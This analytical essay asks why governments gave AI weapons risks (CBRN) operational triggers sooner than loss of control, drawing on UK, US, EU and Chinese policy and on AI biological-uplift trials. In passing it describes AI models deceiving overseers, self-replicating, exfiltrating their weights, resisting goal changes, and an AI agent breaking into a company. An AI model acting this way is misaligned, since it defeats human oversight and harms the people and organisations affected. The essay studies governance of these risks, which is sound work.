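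Kyle also insisted that the institute's work would not change, but its work on loss of control grew. A month after the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* advertised jobs in two teams whose purpose was "to counter loss of control". One team studies how to contain a model that may be working against its operators, and the other studies how to make models follow human intentions. According to the institute's *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, no known technical measure would be reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence, roughly the level at which AI matches people at most mental work. By February 2026 the institute and its partners had put together £27 million for research on this problem and chosen the first 60 projects.

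Commerce Secretary Lutnick's announcement of the American renaming, four months after Kyle's, also left out the risk closest to loss of control. This does not necessarily mean the work stopped, because in Britain the work expanded just after a very similar omission.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) still treats work on national security differently from work on loss of control. It refers to cyber and defence science agencies that work with the institute on national security, but to research grants for loss of control. However, one established security agency has begun to take an interest in loss of control. A House of Lords Library briefing on the subject quotes the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, who thought people should expect MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the institute to be "thinking deeply" about the danger.

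### Burnham puts control first

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who published the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) the next day. Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, where senior MPs question the prime minister. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute believed, though it was very uncertain, that AI capabilities could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It was particularly concerned about companies using AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

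Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
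- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The announcement departs from the usual order by putting human control first. It does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and only its closing reference to bad actors would cover people who might use them. A government can evidently make loss of control its top priority without describing it as a weapons problem.

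It helped that Britain had an institute whose job was to spot AI risks. Its officials had spent three years testing models, and their letter reached the prime minister the day before he spoke. Burnham had also talked to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and he told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Recent events may therefore have influenced him as much as the institute did.

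The proposal is still at the first step of uptake. It contains no threshold and no duty that a test result would trigger, though the institute is to publish draft international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the latest Budget put £500 million into model testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services. The government wants international agreement before it passes a law for AI developers, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

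### The European Union puts them on one list

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. It is part of the Commission's department for digital policy. The Act is patterned on European product-safety law, which lets a manufacturer sell a toy or a lift after showing that it meets common requirements. The Commission has CBRN specialists in other departments, but the AI Office had no weapons laboratories or warhead secrets when it started.

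The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, in this order: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry covers both attacks and accidents, and includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The entry on loss of control covers people's inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model. Its possible causes include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking.

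The duties are the same for each risk. A company that signs the Code defines levels of risk and decides in advance which are acceptable. It then tests its model, adds safeguards and reports to the AI Office. It promises to go ahead with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also report serious incidents, and it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company. The Code would probably require a company to report an agent that broke into another company without injuring anyone, which California's rules might not.

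Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But the Code is a way to comply with the AI Act, which binds every developer that sells in the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 2023. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they sign. Under the Act's timetable, from August 2026 the Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. On paper, these rules take both risks to the fifth step.

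A civilian office with no history of weapons work adopted a weapons trigger as strong as any in the United States, and an identical trigger for loss of control. This suggests that a government doesn't need its own CBRN offices before it can act on AI and weapons.

In a preamble to the Act, European legislators credited their list of risks to "international approaches". They referred to lower barriers to entry for CBRN weapons, much as President Biden had in 2023, and took their phrase about control almost word for word from the Bletchley Declaration. The EU could borrow the CBRN security category without having the offices that handle CBRN security. But it borrowed loss of control just as easily, so the older category seems to have had no advantage when it came to writing a legal duty.

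The AI Office still needed people to do the testing, so in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, with separate contracts for CBRN weapons and loss of control. Since it had to buy expertise in both, neither had much of an advantage at the start. This is roughly what the inheritance argument predicts for a place where nothing was inherited, though one case cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that independent experts wrote the Code. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired one of their groups. A committee of defence officials might have produced a different list.

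### China extends its weapons controls to knowledge

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* came out in September 2025. The national computer emergency response centre and a cybersecurity standards committee issued it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Like the EU's AI Office, these bodies do not specialise in weapons.

Instead of CBRN, the Chinese framework refers to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, the same four groups for which China has long had export controls. It leaves out radiological weapons and includes missiles, which the Pentagon's definition of WMD generally excludes. According to the framework, models learn the basic theory of these weapons from their training data and can look up more. It warns that extremists or terrorists might then learn to design, make and use the weapons, and it explicitly ties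 this risk to the state's existing controls, which would stop working.

The heading for this risk describes a loss of control over weapons knowledge and capabilities, using the same Chinese word that writers on AI use for systems that escape human control. The framework covers that danger in a separate entry about how AI might in future make sudden leaps in intelligence, obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. Version 1.0, from 2024, had a similar warning. The new version gave this danger more prominence by adding preventing loss of control to the framework's basic principles.

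The advice that follows is more concrete for weapons than for loss of control. Developers should keep sensitive data about weapons out of training, which engineers can do and inspectors can check. The main advice on loss of control is to keep AI under human control, which restates the aim.

None of this is binding, and the framework has no weapons trigger. It proposes grading AI by the setting in which people use it, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use, not by its score on a test of weapons knowledge. Chinese law requires providers of public chatbots to assess their services and register them with the authorities, but that system deals mostly with content, including political content. China's internet regulator has taken on both of these risks, which is consistent with the idea that new risks go to established offices, and it has so far treated them as additions to a longer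 list.

### What governments signed together

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on their first joint text on frontier AI. The Bletchley Declaration refers to substantial risks from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It lists cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern but does not use the word "weapons". It names control more plainly than CBRN, which counts against the idea that CBRN would dominate because diplomats had used the category for decades.

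Ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul Ministerial Statement has a paragraph on each risk, and both use the phrase "severe risks". One concerns AI that could help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use "chemical or biological weapons, as well as their means of delivery". The other concerns a model's ability or tendency to "evade human oversight", for example by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or replicating without permission.

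The two paragraphs are equally prominent, but the one on weapons has more support in existing law. Its wording resembles UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which also deals with non-state actors and means of delivery, and the ministers could cite the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions as law that already applied. They had no treaty to cite on evading oversight. There they asked for more empirical data and for developers to build in meaningful human oversight.

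Few operational measures followed for either risk. The ministers planned to work on thresholds at which the risks would be severe and to produce proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and neither Britain nor the United States signed it. The most definite promise made in Seoul came from the 16 companies that agreed to set their own thresholds.

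The summits led to shared research and testing. At Bletchley, governments commissioned the scientific report that Bengio leads, which covers both risks. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before release. A wider network of government institutes also formed, but its joint exercise on AI agents in July 2025 covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Governments probably began with those topics because few would want to share tests for biological weapons with a large group of countries, and tests for loss of control were still immature.

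By September 2026 the emphasis had moved to controlling frontier AI. A group of heads of state issued a statement titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, responded that governments must press companies to immediately limit the use of AI to improve itself. The Manchester Compact would take up the same concern. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Both countries signed at Bletchley, but China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul. Of the two texts, only the Seoul statement mentions weapons.

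## Whether the category caused the uptake

The European Union imposed the same legal duties for weapons and loss of control, though it had no weapons offices of its own. This challenges the central step of the inheritance argument, that existing offices led to earlier adoption. The United States did have CBRN offices in 2023, and that October President Biden assigned a lead department to CBRN threats and none to the evasion of human control. But something else might have put weapons first, and the offices might only have received work that the government would have taken on anyway.

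There are four main rival explanations, and each would leave a different trace in the record.

| Rival explanation | What the record should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction threaten graver harm than other AI risks, and almost everyone condemns them | Officials rank AI risks by expected deaths and treat equally grave risks alike |
| Help with weapons is easier to measure | Reliable tests come first, and the most measurable risks get the earliest rules |
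| AI companies and biosecurity advocates brought the issue to governments | Testimony, briefings and company promises come before the rules and share their wording |
| Evidence of danger compelled action | Strong findings come before the rules, and weak findings slow the work down |

If the inheritance argument is right, then when two risks reach officials at the same time, with similar backing and equally thin evidence, the one with an office ready to handle it should get further.

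### Graver harm, wider condemnation

Almost every government has renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty, and no politician loses votes by opposing them. A president can defend telling a department to keep pathogens away from terrorists without any theory of AI. In 2023, a warning about machines escaping human control was much easier to mock. The condemnation of chemical and biological weapons surely helped adoption, but it is hardly a rival explanation to the category, because the treaties are part of the category governments inherited.

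The seriousness of the risk is easier to separate from the inherited CBRN category. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in late 2025. The experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with competition between developers, and a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. This heading covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-proliferation, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned system or an accident. The top five risks also included "weapons and cyberattacks", which requires a human attacker, but not the separate heading for AI systems that pursue their own goals.

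The survey gives some support to the idea that the gravity of the risk explains the uptake, but its headings overlap too much to rank weapons against loss of control. It also records what experts thought two years after Biden's order, and officials may have thought differently.

Radiological weapons are a better test. A radiological weapon, or dirty bomb, would probably kill few people beyond those near the blast. Yet Biden's 2024 memorandum scheduled classified tests for radiological threats alongside nuclear ones, which the same department handles, and ahead of biological ones. Officials who ranked risks by expected deaths would hardly have put a dirty bomb ahead of an engineered pandemic. The division of work between departments explains that order much better than the severity of the threats does.

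### What officials could measure

Biological risk is not easily measured. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay from SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, contrasts it with hacking. A model can find a flaw, write the code to exploit it and use that code inside a computer system, so a tester sees the result at once. A biological attacker also has to get materials and equipment and make an experiment work. SecureBio therefore expects dangerous biological ability to appear gradually, without one clear threshold.

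Some aspects of loss of control are easier to measure than biological uplift. Testers need only computers to find out whether a model can copy itself, whereas a realistic trial of biological uplift takes a laboratory and weeks of people's time. It is harder to find out whether a model would copy itself without being told to.

The sequence of events also counts against this rival explanation. Biden's 2023 executive order directed the Energy Department to plan tools for evaluating AI models, so officials received the job before they had the tools to do it.

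A related and better explanation is that developers already had remedies for weapons questions, such as training a model to refuse them or adding a classifier. A trigger is useful only if there is something to do when it goes off. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored 12 companies' safety policies, found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". Companies typically described open research problems instead. These are private firms without decades of CBRN bureaucracy, yet their policies also concentrate on set categories such as CBRN and hacking. So part of the gap between weapons and loss of control comes from the state of engineering and would exist even if no government had ever had a WMD office.

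### What the companies brought to Washington

The third rival explanation is the best documented. On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. They promised to give significant attention in their testing to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the effects of giving models tools, self-replication, and social harms such as bias. Four days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might supply the missing knowledge needed for large-scale biological attacks. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector whose consulting firm had tested Anthropic's model, had taken test tubes into a White House briefing to illustrate what a chatbot could help someone assemble.

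The wording of Biden's order fits this account closely. It required companies to report any test results on four subjects, from biological weapons to self-replication, and each has a counterpart in the July commitments, in the same sequence. The drafters seem to have started from a list that the companies had already accepted.

That list included self-replication, however, so the companies had raised both risks. Senators also heard about both on the same day, when the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified alongside Amodei and warned about losing control of advanced AI. Officials then wrote both risks into the order but found a lead department for only one.

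Lobbying can explain how the two risks got into the text. It explains less well why they fared differently afterwards, unless the companies pressed much harder on biology in private. They may have done so, since Amodei concentrated on biology in his testimony and placed the dangers of autonomous systems further in the future.

The first company frameworks also covered both risks. Anthropic's framework, from September 2023, set thresholds for catastrophic misuse and for autonomous abilities. OpenAI's followed in December, after the order, and included CBRN threats and model autonomy among its four categories. OpenAI later said this was "well before" models came near the dangerous levels.

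Many of the people who raised the alarm about biology had a background in government biodefence. Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, had advised federal agencies long before it tested chatbots. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) recalls years at a contractor where "the badge said industry" but the work was for the US government. Turner lists 20 organisations, apart from the AI companies, that now do or fund work on AI and biosecurity.

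After decades of public spending on biodefence, professionals in the field outside government could explain a new danger in terms that officials already used. The third rival explanation therefore partly describes an indirect effect of the inherited category. Researchers and campaigners also worked on loss of control, but few of them came from security agencies or their contractors.

Practitioners were not the most worried people, though. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on Olvera's interviews with biosecurity professionals who had decades of laboratory experience. They thought biological weapons were hard to make and poor weapons, because an attacker can't aim a virus or control its timing. Olvera argues that advocacy and policy groups have incentives to focus on the worst cases, while the people who know most rarely write in public. Callahan, who ran the WMD office,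 was also fairly calm. If the experts inside government were calmer than the advocates outside it, the concern about AI probably began outside the offices, which gave it a place in government.

### What anyone knew in October 2023

If evidence compelled governments to act, it should have come before the order. By then testers had shown that models would give out information relevant to biological weapons, but people can also find such information online, so this did not demonstrate uplift. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, reports only one known earlier study that compared a model with existing sources, and RAND had published it that same month.

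*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND study in which teams of three played attackers. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 15 teams each planned how to reach one of four harmful outcomes by biological means. All of them could use the internet, and some also had one of two chatbots. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh thought that RAND's broader public claim, that such models do not increase the risk, may have overstated the results of a study of written plans.

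OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, gave them all internet access, and randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well. The participants answered questions about five stages of making and using a biological weapon. Graders scored the answers out of 10 for accuracy without knowing which came from GPT-4 users. GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the public version might have helped them less. OpenAI described the result as a mild uplift at most, and too uncertain to be conclusive.

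The order came three months before the first two controlled comparisons, neither of which found a clear effect. The weapons work did not slow down afterwards. Callahan's office delivered its assessment that April, and in October Biden told several agencies to build classified tests.

Officials may have had better evidence in private, such as the results of Anthropic's tests. They may also have reasoned that a pandemic is too terrible to wait for proof, which is a good reason to act early. But forecasts about loss of control, some made at the same Senate hearing, did not lead to a department being given a deadline. Thin evidence for both risks cannot explain why one got further. Private evidence might explain it, but only the officials or their papers can show whether any existed.

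### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public laboratory trial came out more than two years after the order. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted five harmless tasks that stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, without being taught the techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

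The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). No single task showed a significant difference. Growing human cells came closest, with 68.8 per cent succeeding with AI and 55.3 per cent without it.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline suggests. The researchers planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it, but so few people finished that the comparison lost most of its statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely,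 with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

Tests done on a computer gave much more alarming results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and design problems in biology, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores for comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

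For a while, the obvious way to reconcile these results was to say that AI can supply knowledge but not manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found a second explanation in the laboratory participants' chat records and notebooks: the models of 2025 had often given wrong advice. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly because the right pieces were among those they requested. Only 29 went on to use the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that the 2025 models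 made.

The null result therefore no longer describes current models. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that lack of lab experience was never a dependable protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Olvera's interviewees would presumably disagree. Researchers were still debating this three years after Biden's order, so officials cannot have settled it before he signed.

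### When companies set off their own triggers

AI companies acted before the argument was settled. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without proof that the model needed them. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing them before any model required them. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials had found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, though earlier trials of this general kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

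OpenAI made a similar choice that July. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* said the company would treat the product as "High" in biological and chemical capability, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5 in August. *Risky Business*, by NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers.

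A year later the companies were more definite. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. In November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

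A developer's firm judgment that a model had crossed a weapons threshold therefore came long after Biden's taskings. The evidence has since moved towards the officials' fears, which counts in favour of their foresight, but it cannot have caused a decision they had already made.

The 2025 decisions also suggest how a category can keep affecting what companies do after it is adopted. Once a company has put weapons into a framework and promised safeguards above a threshold, doubt about whether a new model crosses that threshold is enough to bring the safeguards in, without another argument about whether weapons belong in the framework. The choice of categories in 2023 may therefore have mattered more than any test result since.

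Companies have given more attention to loss of control without help from any WMD office. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to the danger that its own models are misaligned. In September the company raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Hacking had offices too

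Government offices were responsible for computer security long before hacking had a trigger, so an office alone is not enough to produce one. An interagency committee has overseen the security of the government's most sensitive computer systems since 1990, and the NSA is much older. SecureBio points out that specialists had warned for years that models were close to being useful in real attacks. Biden acted on hacking, with deadlines in 2023 and classified tests in 2024, but no president ordered officials to set a formal threshold for dangerous hacking ability until June 2026, two months after Anthropic put Mythos on restricted release.

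The order's text in the Federal Register does not mention Mythos. SecureBio says Mythos moved hacking to the top of Washington's AI agenda, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine traces much of the concern behind the order to powerful new models.

Davis Wright Tremaine recounts that in May Trump declined to sign a very similar version of the order he later signed, because he worried about stifling innovation. *Politico* published a leaked draft on 22 May, and Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found the final text nearly identical to it. The main change cut the government's early access to a model from a maximum of 90 days to 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some in the industry had pushed for 14. BGR also notes that the final version added the Commerce Secretary to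 the officials to be consulted.

The threshold imposes no duty on developers, who choose whether to offer the government early access. Under one clause, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine still wondered whether officials would use the review to extract concessions, since the threshold is secret and they can change it without telling anyone.

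Ten days after Trump signed a text that disclaimed licensing, his administration imposed it under a different law. On 9 June, Anthropic had launched Fable for the public and, in collaboration with the government, a new Mythos for a small group of defenders (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The Commerce Department sent its licence letter three days later and reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. SecureBio describes officials as improvising through informal contacts.

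Evidence explains events much better for hacking than for CBRN weapons. Hacking had offices, secrets, specialists and presidential attention, but the threshold still came only after a model alarmed people. Companies' findings soon supported this alarm. OpenAI concluded in August that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in a new model, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as the company's first model to reach that level.

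The offices did influence the form of the response once officials were alarmed. Trump's drafters could name the agencies, rely on people who already knew the subject and set deadlines of 30 and 60 days. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, the administration took about as long to reach its September accord, but there it asked companies to monitor themselves and hire auditors. The comparison is imperfect because the break-in was also a cyberattack, but a shock prompted the response in both cases.

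The United States has older offices for biological weapons but no equivalent of the June order. SecureBio notes that policymakers have not decided who may declare that a model has crossed a biological threshold, or what should happen next.

### An army that neglected germs

Biological defence is a harder case for the inheritance argument, because an office had the mandate and did little with it. In the 1940s the US Army gave its Chemical Corps the job of defending troops against both chemical and biological weapons. Smith (2014) argues in *American Biodefense* that the armed forces then neglected biological defence for decades in research, equipment and doctrine. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States began spending billions of dollars a year on biodefence, but most of the money came from the Department of Health and Human Services.

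Smith thinks ideas inside the organisation caused the neglect. Officers pictured war as bullets, blast and fragments, and disease did not fit that picture. According to a review of Smith's *American Biodefense* for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he thinks one symptom of the neglect was the habit of folding threats like disease into broad acronyms that hid the differences between them. CBRN is such an acronym, and it now describes the Chemical Corps' mission. A shared category may therefore do harm. If chemists get the money for "chemical and biological defence", they may spend it on gas masks while everyone believes that someone is dealing with germs.

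Smith contrasts this theory with two more familiar ones, that policy responds to threats and that it results from agencies competing for territory. Kavita Berger, a biosecurity specialist, is not persuaded by Smith's theory. In the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), she disputes Smith's claim that Washington knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme throughout the Cold War. Other historians have concluded that it knew very little before a Soviet scientist defected in 1989. If she is right, the army may have neglected biological defence because it saw no pressing threat, which would suggest that evidence shaped policy more than ideas did. Berger also argues that Smith gives too little weight to the Army's own institute for infectious diseases, and notes that chemistry and biology have been converging.

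Either way, having an office did not guarantee attention. On Smith's account, the staff must also see the problem as their kind of problem. The inheritance argument therefore depends somewhat less on its first premise, that governments had offices, and more on its second, that officials could describe AI help as a familiar threat. Callahan's staff could do so easily. If Biden had assigned the evasion of human control to the same staff, they might have treated it much as the Chemical Corps treated disease.

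### A judgment, and the papers that could change it

The category helped, but it was not sufficient, as the Chemical Corps and the long wait for a hacking threshold both show. It was also not necessary for every kind of uptake, since European officials without weapons offices wrote binding rules. The part of the category that came closest to being necessary was the Energy Department's control of nuclear secrets, because no company alone could lawfully have written and graded tests involving those secrets.

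The CBRN category explains the breadth of the weapons work, and how easily officials could assign it, better than it explains its timing. If no government had ever grouped the four weapons together, companies and biosecurity advocates would still have gone to Washington in 2023, and Biden would probably have ordered work on AI and biological weapons at about the same time. The Energy Department would still have tested for nuclear secrets. But chemical and radiological weapons had few advocates of their own in the AI debate, so officials might have left them out or reached them much later.

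This judgment rests on public documents, which record decisions but give few reasons for them. The most useful missing records are the drafts of the 2023 order and the departments' comments on them. The inheritance argument would be much stronger if an early draft made a department responsible for the risk of AI evading human control and the department declined in writing. If no draft did so and no one asked for it, low concern may have been the cause, and the lack of a responsible office a result of it. Notes from the talks before the July 2023 commitments would show whether the companies or the White House proposed the list of risks. Briefing papers would show what private evidence officials had seen.

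The leaked draft of the 2026 order was revealing even though little changed between versions, but no comparable draft of Biden's order is public. Under the Presidential Records Act, people can begin to request his White House papers in January 2030, and some may stay closed for seven more years.

Berger faulted Smith for relying on present-day experts to explain what officers had decided decades earlier. The people who drafted the 2023 order are still available, so researchers could interview them now and ask whether they looked for an office to handle loss of control and, if so, which departments they approached.
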